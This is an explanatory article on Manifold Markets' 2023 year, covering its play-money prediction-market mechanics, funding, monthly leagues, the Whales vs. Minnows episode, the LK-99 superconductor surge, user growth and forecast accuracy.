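# Manifold Markets in 2023: growth, gamification and community

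## How Manifold worked and who ran it

Manifold, called Manifold Markets in 2023, is a website where anyone can open a prediction market and bet on it with play money. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. In 2023, its second full year, the company rebuilt much of the product and added competitive monthly leagues. It also drew a burst of visitors interested in a claimed room-temperature superconductor and held its first conference, Manifest.

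In a prediction market, people trade claims about the future. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner, 2023) describes the standard design, in which participants trade shares in each possible outcome, and a share pays $1 if its outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price therefore works as a probability. If shares in a candidate's victory cost 50 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, each share is worth 60 cents to that trader on average, so the trader buys, which pushes the price up. Anyone who thinks the price has gone too far can profit by betting the other way.

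Manifold users bet with mana, written M, instead of dollars. In 2023 the company sold mana at about 100 to the dollar. Users could not turn it back into cash, but they could donate it to charity as real money. David Chee, interviewing a top-ranked bettor for the company's newsletter, valued a profit of 30,332 mana at $303 on that basis. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who began trading on the site in September 2023, did not think the charity option was enough to stop most people from treating mana as play money.

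### Three choices at launch

In the early 2022 launch announcement, James Grugett said Manifold differed from older platforms such as Metaculus, Kalshi and PredictIt in who asks the questions, who settles them, and what people bet with.

Anyone could create a market on Manifold, whereas a small staff chose the questions on older sites. Grugett compared the older approach to a Twitter where users had to email the chief executive to post each tweet, an analogy he borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander. Even a generous gatekeeper would prevent most of what people use Twitter for. Grugett wanted creating a market to be as easy as posting a poll. Unlike a poll, which counts everyone equally, a market makes people stake something scarce, so those who keep getting things wrong lose their influence over the price.

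The creator of a market also resolved it, which meant deciding how the question had turned out and therefore who received the payouts. Grugett thought that a platform that insists on objective criteria ends up with whatever questions are easy to judge, whereas a creator free to use personal judgement could ask "Will I enjoy moving to Miami". He also thought that putting one person in charge made things simpler even for objective questions.

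Grugett admitted that a creator could lie, or could honestly disagree with the bettors, who had no recourse. Alexander had already worried about this in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, calling the idea the "Chaotic Evil" version of a prediction market. Creators have a reason to build a reputation by ruling fairly, but also a reason to exploit that reputation later with false rulings. Congdon (2022), an early user, pointed out in *Manifold Markets* that betting mana on a near-certain outcome is really a bet on the creator's reputation, and on the creator resolving the market at all.

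Bayesian Investor was less troubled by creators resolving their own markets. On other platforms, an employee typically acts as a lawyer when someone proposes a question and as a judge when it falls due, which limits the number of questions and still leaves traders dissatisfied. Manifold traders could spread their play money over many markets, so they lost little from one bad ruling. According to a later version of its FAQ, Manifold allowed moderators to overturn creators' resolutions in exceptional circumstances.

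Manifold used play money so that newcomers could trade as soon as they signed in, without the credit card a real-money site would require. Grugett believed the forecasts would stay accurate as long as some players were trading to win, though at launch the site itself had produced little evidence for this. Bayesian Investor adds that play money escapes American commodities regulation and gambling law, and that a company issuing its own currency can subsidise markets at no cost to itself. Manifold (2023) also made the regulatory point in an August letter to investors, arguing that a site waiting for official approval would have missed the superconductor news.

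Play-money markets lack some of the protection against manipulation that large financial markets have, where hedge funds are ready to trade against anyone who distorts a price. Bayesian Investor still thought manipulation on Manifold seemed rare, because competent long-standing traders had accumulated enough mana to dominate newer ones. Bayesian Investor judged the prices good enough for many smaller decisions, but not for any that affect billions of dollars.

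### One trade, step by step

Manifold used an automated market maker, a formula that always offers a price for YES and NO shares, so people could bet without waiting for someone to take the other side. Without it, a bettor might have waited days, because many of the site's thousands of user-made markets attracted only a handful of people. At first the site used a pari-mutuel system, in which the winners divide a pool and later bets can shrink an earlier bettor's payout. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, yes-or-no markets created after 15 March 2022 instead fixed the payout at the time of purchase. The company drew inspiration from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and from a suggestion by a user called Pepe.

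The rule depends on the fact that one YES share and one NO share together always pay exactly M1, however the question turns out. For every M1 that comes in, the market maker can therefore create one of each without ever owing more than it holds. It keeps a pool of both kinds. In the simplest form, without fees, the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares must come out the same after every trade, and the probability of YES equals the NO shares divided by all the shares in the pool. (NO goes on top because a pool short of YES shares has been selling a lot of them.)

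In a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares, the product is 10,000 and the probability is 100/200, or 50%. A bettor now spends M50 on YES.

| Stage | YES in pool | NO in pool | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 50% |
| M50 becomes 50 YES and 50 NO | 150 | 150 | 22,500 | (mid-trade) |
| The bettor takes 83.3 YES | 66.7 | 150 | 10,000 | 69.2% |

In the middle row the product is above 10,000, so the market maker gives the bettor YES shares until the product falls back to 10,000. With 150 NO shares in the pool, that leaves 10,000/150, or about 66.7, YES shares, and the bettor receives the other 83.3. The new probability is 150/216.7, or about 69%. In general, a stake of *m* in a pool of *y* YES and *n* NO shares buys *m* + *my*/(*n* + *m*) YES shares.

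The bettor has paid an average of M0.60 per share, which is more than the opening price and less than the closing one. If the answer is YES, the shares pay M83.3, a profit of M33.3. That profit comes out of the pool, which started with M100 and now holds only 66.7 winning shares. If the answer is NO, the bettor loses the M50 and the pool gains it. The pool therefore subsidizes traders whose estimates are more accurate than the current price. In 2022 its mana came from the M100 fee for creating a market, and creators got some mana back through trading fees. The 2022 fee was 10% of the stake multiplied by the remaining chance of the outcome not happening, or about M1.5 for this trade.

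A market's liquidity is the mana behind its prices, and the more there is, the less a single bet moves them. In a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, an M50 bet on YES buys 97.6 shares and raises the probability only from 50% to 52.4%.

*Designing prediction markets*, a derivation on the forum LessWrong, shows that the constant-product rule follows from a natural pricing requirement. If each tiny fraction of a share must cost exactly the current probability, and the probability is the NO fraction of the pool, the product of the two pools must stay constant. Other probability formulas would give other rules. This pricing also gives bettors a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 69% should stop at about M50 in the small pool above, because the next share would cost more than it is worth to them. Frongillo and colleagues prove more generally that every market maker in a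 broad class that includes Uniswap's corresponds to a proper scoring rule, a reward scheme under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The incentive works for a bettor who wants the largest expected payout and cannot influence the outcome.

In practice, prices still got stuck. According to the 2022 guide, creators chose an opening probability, but Bayesian Investor wrote in early 2024 that every market seemed to open at 50% and that neglected ones stayed too close to it. One market gave a 7% chance that medicine would master head transplants within ten years. Few people bet NO because, although it looked almost certain to win, it meant tying up M93 for up to a decade to collect M100, a return of less than 1% a year.

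### Money and experiments, 2021 and 2022

The founders started work in late November 2021 and had a first version running within three weeks. None of them had a background in prediction markets. That winter Alexander awarded them $20,000 through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, from a grant round that had drawn 656 applications, although he admitted he had no idea how the scheme would turn out.

Most of the other early money came from funders close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. *April 2023*, a payout report from the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a $200,000 grant made in February 2022 to support the three founders for four months. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated the application, thought keeping three strong engineers together was worth the money whatever became of play-money markets. In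 a note added in June 2023, Zhang still rated the team's speed and cohesion highly but had grown "more confused" about the grant's total value, partly because money for such causes had become scarcer.

Zhang also recommended grants for the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund attached to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and in March 2022 offered to lead Manifold's first investment round. According to Chen, who publishes notes as akrolsmir, the terms were $250,000 at a valuation cap of $10 million (the highest company value at which the money would later convert into shares), and another $750,000 if Manifold raised the same amount elsewhere. The Future Fund separately gave $500,000 for markets whose winnings went to charity. The founders set up a nonprofit to receive that grant, which later became Manifund and moved into other kinds of grant-making. FTX collapsed in November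 2022. By then Manifold had another backer, the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists $343,000 from him for general support in the first half of that year.

The team spent 2022 experimenting. It built markets with open-ended and numeric answers, lent users mana against their long-term bets, ran private copies of the site for a student fellowship, and worked with researchers on predicting which psychology studies would replicate. In a mid-year review signed akrolsmir (2022), Chen gave the product seven out of ten for polish, named charity markets and open-ended questions among Manifold's innovations, and conceded that there had been "not a lot of growth" in usage. The loans had run into execution problems, long-term markets were hard to reward properly, and Manifold had so many possible uses that it was difficult to decide what to build next.

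### The team, and working in public

Ian Phillips was the first hire, as founding engineer, and later became a fourth cofounder. David Chee wrote for the newsletter and was the contact for users reporting misconduct. In the summer of 2023 the company hired an advertising consultant, one of the site's top traders. Chen left in April 2024. In an interview recorded that year, Van Nostrand and Chen put Manifold at "about six people" and Manifund at about three. They gave no headcount for the start or end of 2023, so it is unclear how much the team grew during 2023. Chen doubted that the company had been disciplined about hiring, and said James Grugett sometimes thought it had hired people before it had a product the market wanted.

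Manifold had worked remotely from the start, with Chen in San Francisco and the Grugetts in Austin, Texas. In 2022 most pairs of colleagues held weekly calls, and the whole team met in person every month or two for a week or two. Early destinations included the Bahamas and Mexico City. These trips continued in 2023, when the team spent the first two weeks of August in Puerto Rico and held a meetup for users there.

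Manifold published its salaries, meeting notes, finances and source code. A public page titled *An experiment in radical transparency* covered pay and ownership. At the end of 2023, each of the three original founders held 22% of the company, investors held 17.5% at a valuation cap of $40 million, and the rest was set aside for employees. Instead of a salary, Chen took 9.9 million mana a year, which would have cost about $99,000 to buy but could not be exchanged for cash.

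Chen had pushed for openness from early on, after noticing growing goodwill towards other small companies that operated openly. In the interview, Chen said openness drew users into the company's decisions and helped with recruiting. Phillips got in touch after the founders posted their charity-market application publicly, and liked how they talked with users on the chat service Discord. Chen could not recall any engineer using the published figures to demand the same salary as a colleague. The drawbacks Chen had listed in 2022 were distraction, mostly from Discord, and time lost to reviewing code and seeking consensus.

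These judgements come from the policy's chief advocate and concern a very small company. Chen called the policy's value at larger sizes "very unproven". The openness also had limits. Perhaps five devoted users read the daily meeting notes, and the team discussed sensitive matters in private documents or in person, so a serious quarrel in 2023 could easily have left no public trace.

Much of the evidence about Manifold's year therefore comes from Manifold, and its reliability varies. Outsiders could inspect the code and the usage figures, but the investor letters were written for people whose money the company wanted. In December, Manifold (2023) told investors that it had transformed "a buggy and slow prototype" that year. This description of the old site was harsher than Chen's seven out of ten, and it made the work done since look better. Admissions that reflected badly on the company deserve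 more trust. In 2022 Chen called it "a pretty big failing" that Manifold did not use its markets to help make its own important decisions, such as whom to hire. Nearly two years later, akrolsmir repeated the complaint in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* when leaving the company.

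## New features, monthly leagues and the Whales vs. Minnows market

Manifold made its largest change to trading in 2023 in mid-June, when it rebuilt its multiple-choice markets. These had previously used the pari-mutuel system that Manifold dropped for yes-or-no markets in 2022. In markets created after 14 June, users could bet NO on a single answer, so someone who thought one candidate out of ten was overpriced no longer had to spread a stake across the other nine. Users could also place limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a chosen probability and let a bettor stake a large sum without pushing the price against themselves.

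The new design could waste mana that users added to a running market. Each M1 creates one YES and one NO share, but an answer trading at 80% needs four NO shares in its pool for every YES share, and the site discarded the surplus. *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025) gives an example with three answers at 80%, 10% and 10%, where a user who adds M1,000 raises the value of the pool by only M377. According to the same source, this hardly mattered in 2023 because the company was adding its own liquidity for every trader.

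Older markets stayed on the old formula. Manifold's first attempt to let people add answers to a running market lasted a few hours, until users found they could use it to make free mana. By August the company had extended fixed payouts to free-response markets, where bettors supply the answers.

In the same August letter, Manifold told investors that it had shipped polls, "managrams" (transfers of mana from one user to another), and user reviews with reliability ratings. The ratings gave bettors some warning about creators who resolved markets badly. Dashboards, which are pages of selected markets, were still in development in August but were in use by 19 December, when Bransfield (2023) was seeking funding to fill them with short lists chosen by well-known forecasters. Bransfield counted 37,011 markets on the site and thought this was too many to sort through.

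Private groups are harder to date because Manifold's documentation for programmers, which distinguishes public, curated and private topics (its later name for groups), is undated. Private groups let a community keep its questions to itself without a separate copy of the site like the one the company ran in 2022.

Some users also wanted to bet on people. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/30/2023* (2023) described Manifold "stocks", which were meant to rise and fall with the status of a person, group or idea. No event ever settled them, so a buyer profited only if others later wanted to buy at a higher price, as with a crypto token. Prices were also capped at 100%, so a stock in Elon Musk that opened at 50% in 2000 could never have more than doubled. Manifold's leaders were still looking for a way to tie the stocks to something real.

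### Monthly leagues

Manifold planned its leagues in an internal design note that borrowed from Duolingo, the language-learning app. One argument in the note was that "Duolingo uses them, so they're likely effective." Duolingo has ten tiers, from Bronze to Diamond. It sorts users into groups of 30 and ranks each group for a week, after which those at the top move up a tier and those at the bottom may drop one.

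The other arguments concerned beginners. High scores built up over a long time can discourage newcomers, and a site-wide table may barely change from month to month. A small group gives everyone rivals at a similar level and a fresh start each round. The note's author also hoped that group members would talk to one another, and that a gem beside each name would help readers judge how seriously to take that person.

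The comparison with Duolingo is limited because a Manifold trader's profit comes from other traders or from the company's subsidy, and only partly measures forecasting skill. Everyone in a Duolingo group can earn points by practising, which is the app's purpose.

A contributor marked "J" proposed grouping people by portfolio value (the total worth of their mana and bets) and ranking each group by profit. Bronze would cover portfolios below M1,100, Silver M1,100 to M2,000 and Gold M2,000 to M5,000, with Diamond starting at M1 million. Portfolio value almost never went negative and grew steadily for people who bet every day. J added that using it also "Encourages buying Mana". Someone with M1,000 could have moved up to Silver by buying a dollar's worth of mana, without becoming a better forecaster, but would then have competed against richer opponents.

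The leagues that shipped lasted a month instead of a week, which gave bets more time to pay off, and kept promotion and demotion between tiers. In its December letter to investors, Manifold listed them among the year's achievements under "gamification". Members competed for mana and a rank shown on their profiles. Manifund's *Six Projects in Search of an Investor* includes a pitch to add brass trophies shaped like Foldy, the site's mascot, on the grounds that the top users already had plenty of mana and the rank was not prominent enough to excite them.

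A monthly profit ranking favours people who react quickly to news, trade often and have more mana to stake. It offers little reward for correcting a price on a question about 2033, because that bet adds nothing to the month's score unless the price moves before the month ends. It also doesn't reward writing a clear question or explaining a forecast in the comments.

Leagues can also encourage bad bets. Under the market maker's pricing, bettors maximize their expected profit by betting according to their true beliefs, but a league player wants a high rank. Suppose a player is M250 short of promotion on the last day and finds an outcome priced at 25% whose true chance is 20%. A stake of M100 buys about 400 shares if the price barely moves. The bet loses M20 on average, but it has a one in five chance of earning M300 and winning promotion. If losing M100 would not lower the player's rank, the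 bet is worth making for the chance of promotion, even though it pushes the price further from the true chance.

### Ranked, subsidised and unlisted markets

Once profits counted towards a competition, Manifold had to decide which ones to include. Under its community rules, each market had three settings that moderators could change separately.

Markets were ranked by default, meaning they counted towards the leagues. Moderators could exclude coin flips, markets about the leagues themselves, and questions that could never resolve or could resolve only one way, such as "Will all humans die by AI?" They could also exclude questions whose answers only the creator and close friends could know, such as whether the creator would eat pizza that night. A personal market could stay ranked if the creator did not trade, gave friends no inside advantage and said at the outset what evidence would settle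 it.

The company gave bonuses to subsidised markets. Moderators could withdraw them from spam, near-duplicates, gambling-like questions and self-referential markets, whose outcomes depend on the betting in them. Personal questions no longer counted towards the leagues, but they were not on that list, so their creators could still earn bonuses. Unlisted markets were hidden from public view but open to anyone with the link. They never counted towards the leagues and earned no bonuses by default.

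For each of the first 50 traders other than the creator, Manifold paid bonuses of M5 to the creator and M20 to the market's liquidity. After that the rates fell to M1 and M5, up to 10,000 traders. A market with 120 such traders therefore earned its creator 50 × 5 + 70 × 1 = M320 and gained 50 × 20 + 70 × 5 = M1,350 in liquidity.

The rules page is undated, and older pages give a different schedule. An FAQ that Manifold published before June 2023 lists the same M5 bonus for the creator, but only for the first 100 traders. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* also sets a limit of 100 traders, with M20 of liquidity added for each, and only in yes-or-no markets.

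| Traders | Creator's bonus, older schedule | Creator's bonus, later schedule | Added liquidity, older schedule | Added liquidity, later schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | M250 | M250 | M1,000 | M1,000 |
| 120 | M500 | M320 | M2,000 | M1,350 |
| 1,000 | M500 | M1,200 | M2,000 | M5,750 |

The later schedule must date from after the leagues began in 2023, because the same page uses them to define ranked markets, and from before Manifold's 2024 economic overhaul, which removed the subsidised setting. The M320 and M1,350 figures could therefore belong to the second half of 2023 or to early 2024. The two schedules pay the same for markets with 50 traders or fewer, and most markets were that small. In *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle*, a user discussion from November 2025, Eliza (2025) confirmed the basic rates of M5 and M20 and noted that the rules were still on the site long after the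 setting had gone.

The liquidity mattered more to creators than the direct bonus. The bonus was M5 per trader, so a creator needed 20 traders to recover the M100 cost of a market. Eliza recalled that three or four were often enough, because creators also traded against the liquidity the company added. Four traders brought M20 in bonuses and M80 in liquidity, or M100 in all, and a creator who knew the subject well could win much of the M80. Eliza had benefited from this and liked the idea that a handful of interested people could sustain a niche question. But the system also rewarded people for creating dozens of repetitive daily markets, which crowded the site's feeds and search results.

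Manifold had already closed a similar loophole, in which users added liquidity to a market, placed a bet, and then withdrew the liquidity to make their profit graphs look better. Manifold explained in *What is the liquidity pool?* that it had stopped withdrawals and now added new liquidity slowly, at random moments.

### Whales vs. Minnows

In April 2023, Isaac King, a prolific market creator, opened Whales vs. Minnows, a self-referential market that proved to be the most expensive of its kind. Traders bet on whether they would collectively hold at least 10,000 YES shares for every trader holding NO. Whales, the users with far more mana than most, could win by buying YES shares. Minnows needed to get more people to hold NO, since each holder counted equally regardless of how many shares they had.

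With 400 to 600 people holding NO, the YES side needed 4 to 6 million shares, and each new minnow raised the target by 10,000. At a price of 50%, 10,000 shares cost about M5,000, or $50 at the rate Manifold charged for mana, and they cost more as the price climbed. The NO side could recruit minnows for $2 each, so at a price of 50% or higher, the whales had to spend at least 25 times as much to offset each recruit.

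King put in roughly $30,000. That would buy M3 million, or 6 million YES shares at an average price of 50%, just enough to match 600 minnows. Recruiting another hundred minnows would have cost $200, while matching them would have taken another million shares, at about $5,000. A whale who stopped buying risked losing everything already staked, so each purchase added to the incentive to keep buying.

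The contest collapsed on 25 April. By the end, 1,366 people had traded about M6.3 million in the market, and the probability of YES was 8%. Manifold refunded $25,000.

The obvious criticism was that this resembled gambling addiction. Users could not cash out mana, so King was not trying to win money, and one person's spending is weak evidence of how most users behaved. But King still spent a great deal of real money to rescue an earlier stake, and bought the mana from the company that ran the game. By the company's own count, it sold $142,000 of mana in 2023 to more than 1,700 customers, an average of about $84 each. The refund was a sensible response to such a large loss, but it did not change the design that had produced it.

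The market also distorted the site's measure of forecasting skill, because the top trader at the time had made half their profit from it. Catnee, its biggest winner, later lost the winnings on bad predictions. Marcus, who came second, still ranked third among all traders after Manifold stopped counting such profits. Readers could therefore infer little from success in these contests about whether someone could forecast anything else.

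After Whales vs. Minnows, Manifold began hiding similar markets, which users called whalebait. Under the rules on ranked and subsidised markets, they also stopped counting towards leagues and earning bonuses. By 2024 the large ones had almost disappeared. Smaller joke markets survived, and in 2025 Eliza complained that they still reached the front page, where newcomers could lose mana without understanding what they were betting on.

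### What remains in 2026

Leagues still exist, and the ranked setting now affects borrowing too. In *New financial system* (January 2026), Manifold limited new margin loans to listed, ranked and actively traded markets. It also tried paying 5% annual interest on open bets, then withdrew the offer, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

Manifold still pays a bonus for daily betting streaks, but a smaller one. It once started at M10 and rose to M50 a day, whereas the current FAQ lists M5, rising to M25. The reward for referring a new user has risen from M250 to M1,000. Creators still receive a bonus for each trader, but the company no longer adds liquidity as traders arrive. By late 2025 the bonus on a M100 market was M3 per trader, so a creator needed 34 traders to break even. Another user, Stralor, pointed out in the discussion with Eliza that most markets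 never attract that many.

People also still open markets about their own lives. Manifold has long suggested that users motivate themselves by betting YES on a personal goal and letting others bet NO. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Zihan Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested how well such markets forecast. They collected 6,150 markets from 2022 to 2026, in which 1,660 users asked questions such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?" They then rebuilt the price history from the order records and compared the prices with the outcomes.

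The final prices implied that 49.4% of these personal markets would resolve YES, but 45.0% did. In markets on outside events by other creators, the gap was only 0.9 percentage points. The error was largest when the outcome was uncertain. Personal markets priced at 50% resolved YES about 39% of the time, compared with 47% for markets on outside events. Part of the difference arose because personal markets were smaller and differed in other ways, but 1.9 points remained when the researchers compared markets by the same creators at the same price.

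Nearly all the personal markets opened at 50%, and the optimism appeared within the first day of trading, even where the creator never placed a bet. During that day, other users lowered prices on outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such things usually happen, but lowered prices on people's goals by only 0.8 points. They lowered prices by 6.4 points on questions about something the creator would not want, such as a relapse or an illness. The pattern fits a reluctance to bet against other people's hopes, but the traders may also have had little information beyond the goal itself.

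Creators' own orders, often placed in the final day, supplied 38% of the total price movement towards the right answer in personal markets, against 9% in markets on outside events. This gives some support to Manifold's rule against ranking questions that only the creator can judge. Creators picked the winning side more often than strangers, but they bought late, at prices that already reflected much of what they knew, and Chen and colleagues found no advantage in profit per share. Users who had previously traded or commented in a creator's markets did no better than strangers at picking the winning side.

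## User growth and the company's strategy

Manifold built its leagues and streaks to bring people back every day. In its December letter to investors, Manifold (2023) reported that daily active users (DAU, the number of different people using the site in a day) had doubled over the year, while monthly active users (MAU) and total users had each grown fivefold. The site had also drawn 1.7 million visitors, and users had created more than 73,000 markets. (Bransfield's much lower count that month may cover only markets that were still open.)

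If daily use doubles while monthly use grows fivefold, the share of a month's users who are active on a typical day falls to two fifths of its earlier level. This can happen even if established users stay as active as before. Suppose a site grew from 100 daily and 500 monthly users to 200 and 2,500, so that the share fell from 20% to 8%. If the original 500 kept their habits, the 2,000 newcomers accounted for the other 100 daily users. The average newcomer was then active one day in twenty, against one day in five for an established user. If Manifold's growth followed this pattern, most of it came from people who visited occasionally.

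Manifold's user base was small in absolute terms. According to the background notes to a later Manifold market, the site had over 2,000 daily active users and up to 200,000 unique visitors a month in March 2024. If it had about as many daily users in December 2023, it began that year with roughly 1,000.

Revenue was small too. The company reported selling $142,000 of mana in 2023, an average of $84 per customer. If that total includes what King spent on Whales vs. Minnows, the average for everyone else was closer to $66. The total is uncertain because Stephen Grugett, writing to users as SG in *Why pivot* in 2024, put all mana purchases to date at about $130,000, less than the company had reported for 2023 alone. Refunds such as King's could explain the difference. On either figure, a year's sales would have covered little more than one salary the size of Chen's.

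### The superconductor surge

In July 2023, a paper that had not been peer reviewed claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but the known ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. A Manifold user opened a market on whether anyone would replicate the result before 2025. The market had more than 5,000 traders and 40,000 trades by 29 August, according to Manifold's *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor* (2023).

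In August, Manifold (2023) told investors that LK-99 was its largest growth event so far. It had brought 277,000 unique visitors in 30 days and about 3,600 Twitter followers. Daily active users had peaked at 3,500, and some people who had given up on the site had come back. The visitors were about a sixth of the year's total. However, the peak in daily active users equalled only 1.3% of the month's visitors and included some regular users.

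The company thought this vindicated its original strategy, for four reasons. Users had opened good superconductor markets before the story took off, so Manifold had something to promote. Play money let people arriving from Twitter start betting at once. It also meant that Manifold, unlike Kalshi, did not have to wait for regulators. Finally, the swings in the probability became news themselves, which drew in more people.

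Scott Alexander's experience supports the second reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), he wrote that he bet $100 on Kalshi and would have bet more if loading the money had not taken so long. But his bet shows that regulation had not kept Kalshi out altogether, since it had a market running while the odds were still worth betting against.

None of the four reasons explains why earlier Manifold markets had not spread as widely. The company guessed that LK-99 was a rare important question on which no trusted authority could say how plausible the claim was, and that its own standing on Twitter had finally reached a tipping point. Of these two factors, the company could influence only its standing on Twitter.

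The forecast was poor. Prices rose into the 40s before dropping to between 5% and 10% by late August. Alexander's evidence that 40% was too high came from who had bet on each side, since one failure can't prove a 40% forecast wrong. The largest NO bets came from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), Manifold's record-holding traders and two of its founders, while the largest YES bets came from people with no such record. He concluded that the market had followed media excitement, whereas the smartest physicists he knew were sceptical throughout.

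Alexander thought there was too little money from well-informed traders to outweigh the people who wanted an exciting claim to be true. He had considered blaming play money, because anyone could bet the mana they received for joining, but Kalshi and Polymarket, a cryptocurrency exchange where people bet real money, had also reached the 40s or 50s. If he was right, Manifold's growth was hurting its accuracy, because its price swings attracted people from Twitter, who were the most likely to have heard the exciting version. The episode is also an exception to Bayesian Investor's view that established traders had enough mana to dominate newer ones.

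Manifold still attracted investment, announcing in its August letter that Liron Shapira had invested $10,000 at a valuation cap of $35 million, up from $25 million. At that cap, $10,000 buys about 0.03% of the company, so the deal is weak evidence of what a larger investor would have paid.

### Keeping users or finding new ones

New users had arrived before without staying. In an undated internal note, apparently written before the leagues launched, a Manifold staff member wrote that thousands of people had signed up over the previous few months and "that hasn't led to growth". The exception was the community around the streamer Destiny, whose members found plenty of markets and activity about their own interests.

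The author had been rereading an account of Duolingo's recovery. Duolingo's staff had found that the retention rate of current users affected the number of daily active users five times as much as the next most important measure. Retention compounds because someone who returns today can return again tomorrow.

In a simple model where 50 people become regular users each day and 90% of regulars return the next day, the number of regulars settles at 50/(1 − 0.9), or 500. Raising the return rate to 95% doubles that to 1,000, the same effect as permanently doubling the number of daily recruits. If 1,000 newcomers arrive at once, about 42 are left after 30 days at a 90% return rate and about 215 at 95%. The user chart in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023) had spikes like this in August, after the superconductor story, and in October. Alexander attributed the October spike to a *New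 York Times* article, with some help from interest in the Middle East.

The note's author therefore wanted to stop worrying about onboarding and rarely used features, and to improve what people saw every time they opened the site. A typical user glanced at a few changed probabilities, placed one bet to keep a streak going, and left. The suggestions included leagues, a feed with better comments and news, and mana rewards for looking at promoted markets for ten seconds. Rewarding people for looking at advertisements might well have increased time on the site, but it would not have improved the forecasts.

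After LK-99, the company put more effort into recruiting users. It planned to "double down" on Twitter and was trying conventional online advertising. It also paid writers to bring their audiences. Manifold's *For rat-adjacent creators*, an undated invitation to the essayist Gwern, offered $1,000 plus a bonus of up to $24,000 that grew with the number of markets created. ("Rat" is short for "rationalist", a member of an online community interested in reasoning and probability.) Paying one creator the maximum would have cost more than a sixth of the 2023 mana revenue. Tying the bonus to the number of markets was an odd way to attract readers, because a writer could earn it with markets that nobody bet on.

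The largest improvement the company reported came in October, when Manifold began showing new users markets on topics they chose at sign-up instead of whatever was trending across the site. Its activation rate, the share of new users who place a bet, rose from about 40% to about 70%.

The company told investors that this was an inflection point. It said people from unfamiliar communities could now find something they liked, so it made sense to spend much more time on outreach and less on the core product. Manifest had brought prestige but no lasting increase in daily active users, and the company wanted to hold other events that would bring one. It also mentioned a growing problem with spammers.

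This was nearly the opposite of the advice in the Duolingo note, whose author had warned that improvements for new users "matter once". Choosing topics could also improve the feed on later visits, but activation measures only whether someone bets, so a person who bets once and never returns counts as a success. The October sign-ups may also have differed from earlier ones because of that month's press coverage. In December, two months after the change, the company's figures still showed daily use growing far more slowly than monthly use.

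### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the December letter, Manifold claimed to be "a credible epistemic institution on the world's most pressing questions". Its examples included the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, Donald Trump's indictment, the boardroom fight at OpenAI, the Israel-Hamas war and superconductors. It also cited favourable coverage by the *New York Times* and by writers such as Matt Levine and Tyler Cowen. That coverage is evidence that influential people had noticed Manifold, but it doesn't show that the site's prices were accurate.

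One test of a forecasting site is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events it prices at 70% happen. Manifold later told visitors that its forecasts were within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. Zihan Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study of personal markets broadly supports this claim for markets on outside events. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely than others. If 40% of all questions resolve YES, a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated.

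A contest on the same questions is a harder test. In January 2023, about 3,300 people entered one by giving probabilities for fifty events. Manifold opened a market on each question, with an average of around 150 traders per market. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) compared the market prices from early in the year with the entries.

| Forecaster | Percentile among contestants |
|---|---|
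| Median superforecaster | 70th |
| Manifold | 89th |
| Average of all participants | 95th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |

Manifold beat most individuals, including the typical superforecaster. It did worse than a simple average of everyone's guesses, which required no trading, and worse even than the median of 150 randomly chosen contestants. Alexander wrote that the market mechanism seemed to be "subtracting value", and asked someone to check. Metaculus also asks many people for probabilities, but it gives more weight to those with good records and adjusts the result with its own algorithm.

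The exact ranking deserves some caution. Fifty questions from a single year is a small sample, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* later disclosed that the scoring rules were ambiguous and that a different reading produced different winners. The prices also predated most of the work described in the December letter. A Manifold user who opened a market on a rematch thought the site had become more accurate as it grew, but traders in that market gave Manifold only an 18% chance of beating Metaculus in the 2024 contest.

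Manifold's prices were useful to at least one strong forecaster, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. He started from those prices, compared them with the superforecasters' answers, and adjusted the result where he strongly disagreed. He outscored all but four of the 4,215 entries in the two rounds of the contest. Alexander thought prediction markets were faster and easier to consult than Metaculus, but not more accurate.

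Speed mattered during the Israel-Hamas war. After an explosion at the Al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza on 17 October, the *New York Times* sent subscribers an alert attributing it to Israel. By that evening, a prediction market that Alexander followed gave only a 10–15% chance that Israel was responsible, and he thought it had reached the right answer sooner than traditional sources. The market opened too late to help anyone in the first few hours.

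Some people close to the site viewed it more modestly. In *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a long-time user with a betting streak of around 400 days saw value in it as "a weird form of social media". Chen described its niche as "a fun game to bet on the news" when he left in April 2024.

### Cash prizes and the return to play money

Chen's departure was partly a reaction to the growth strategy. Writing as akrolsmir, he said that for about a year the priorities had been to "grow DAU" or to reach a Series A, a start-up's first large round of venture capital. He accepted that these mattered to the business but found them "deeply uninspiring". He was more troubled when the team's work captured people's attention and got them addicted. The team was spending its time adjusting onboarding and the feed for small gains. The community also had fewer of the "weird mechanism geeks" he liked, and more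 speculation, which he didn't like.

He also argued that a yes-or-no market conveys too little information to guide most decisions, and that writing a precise question removes much of what made it interesting. He expected AI systems to eventually do most betting and forecasting, and thought too little time was left to build a social network on the scale of Reddit.

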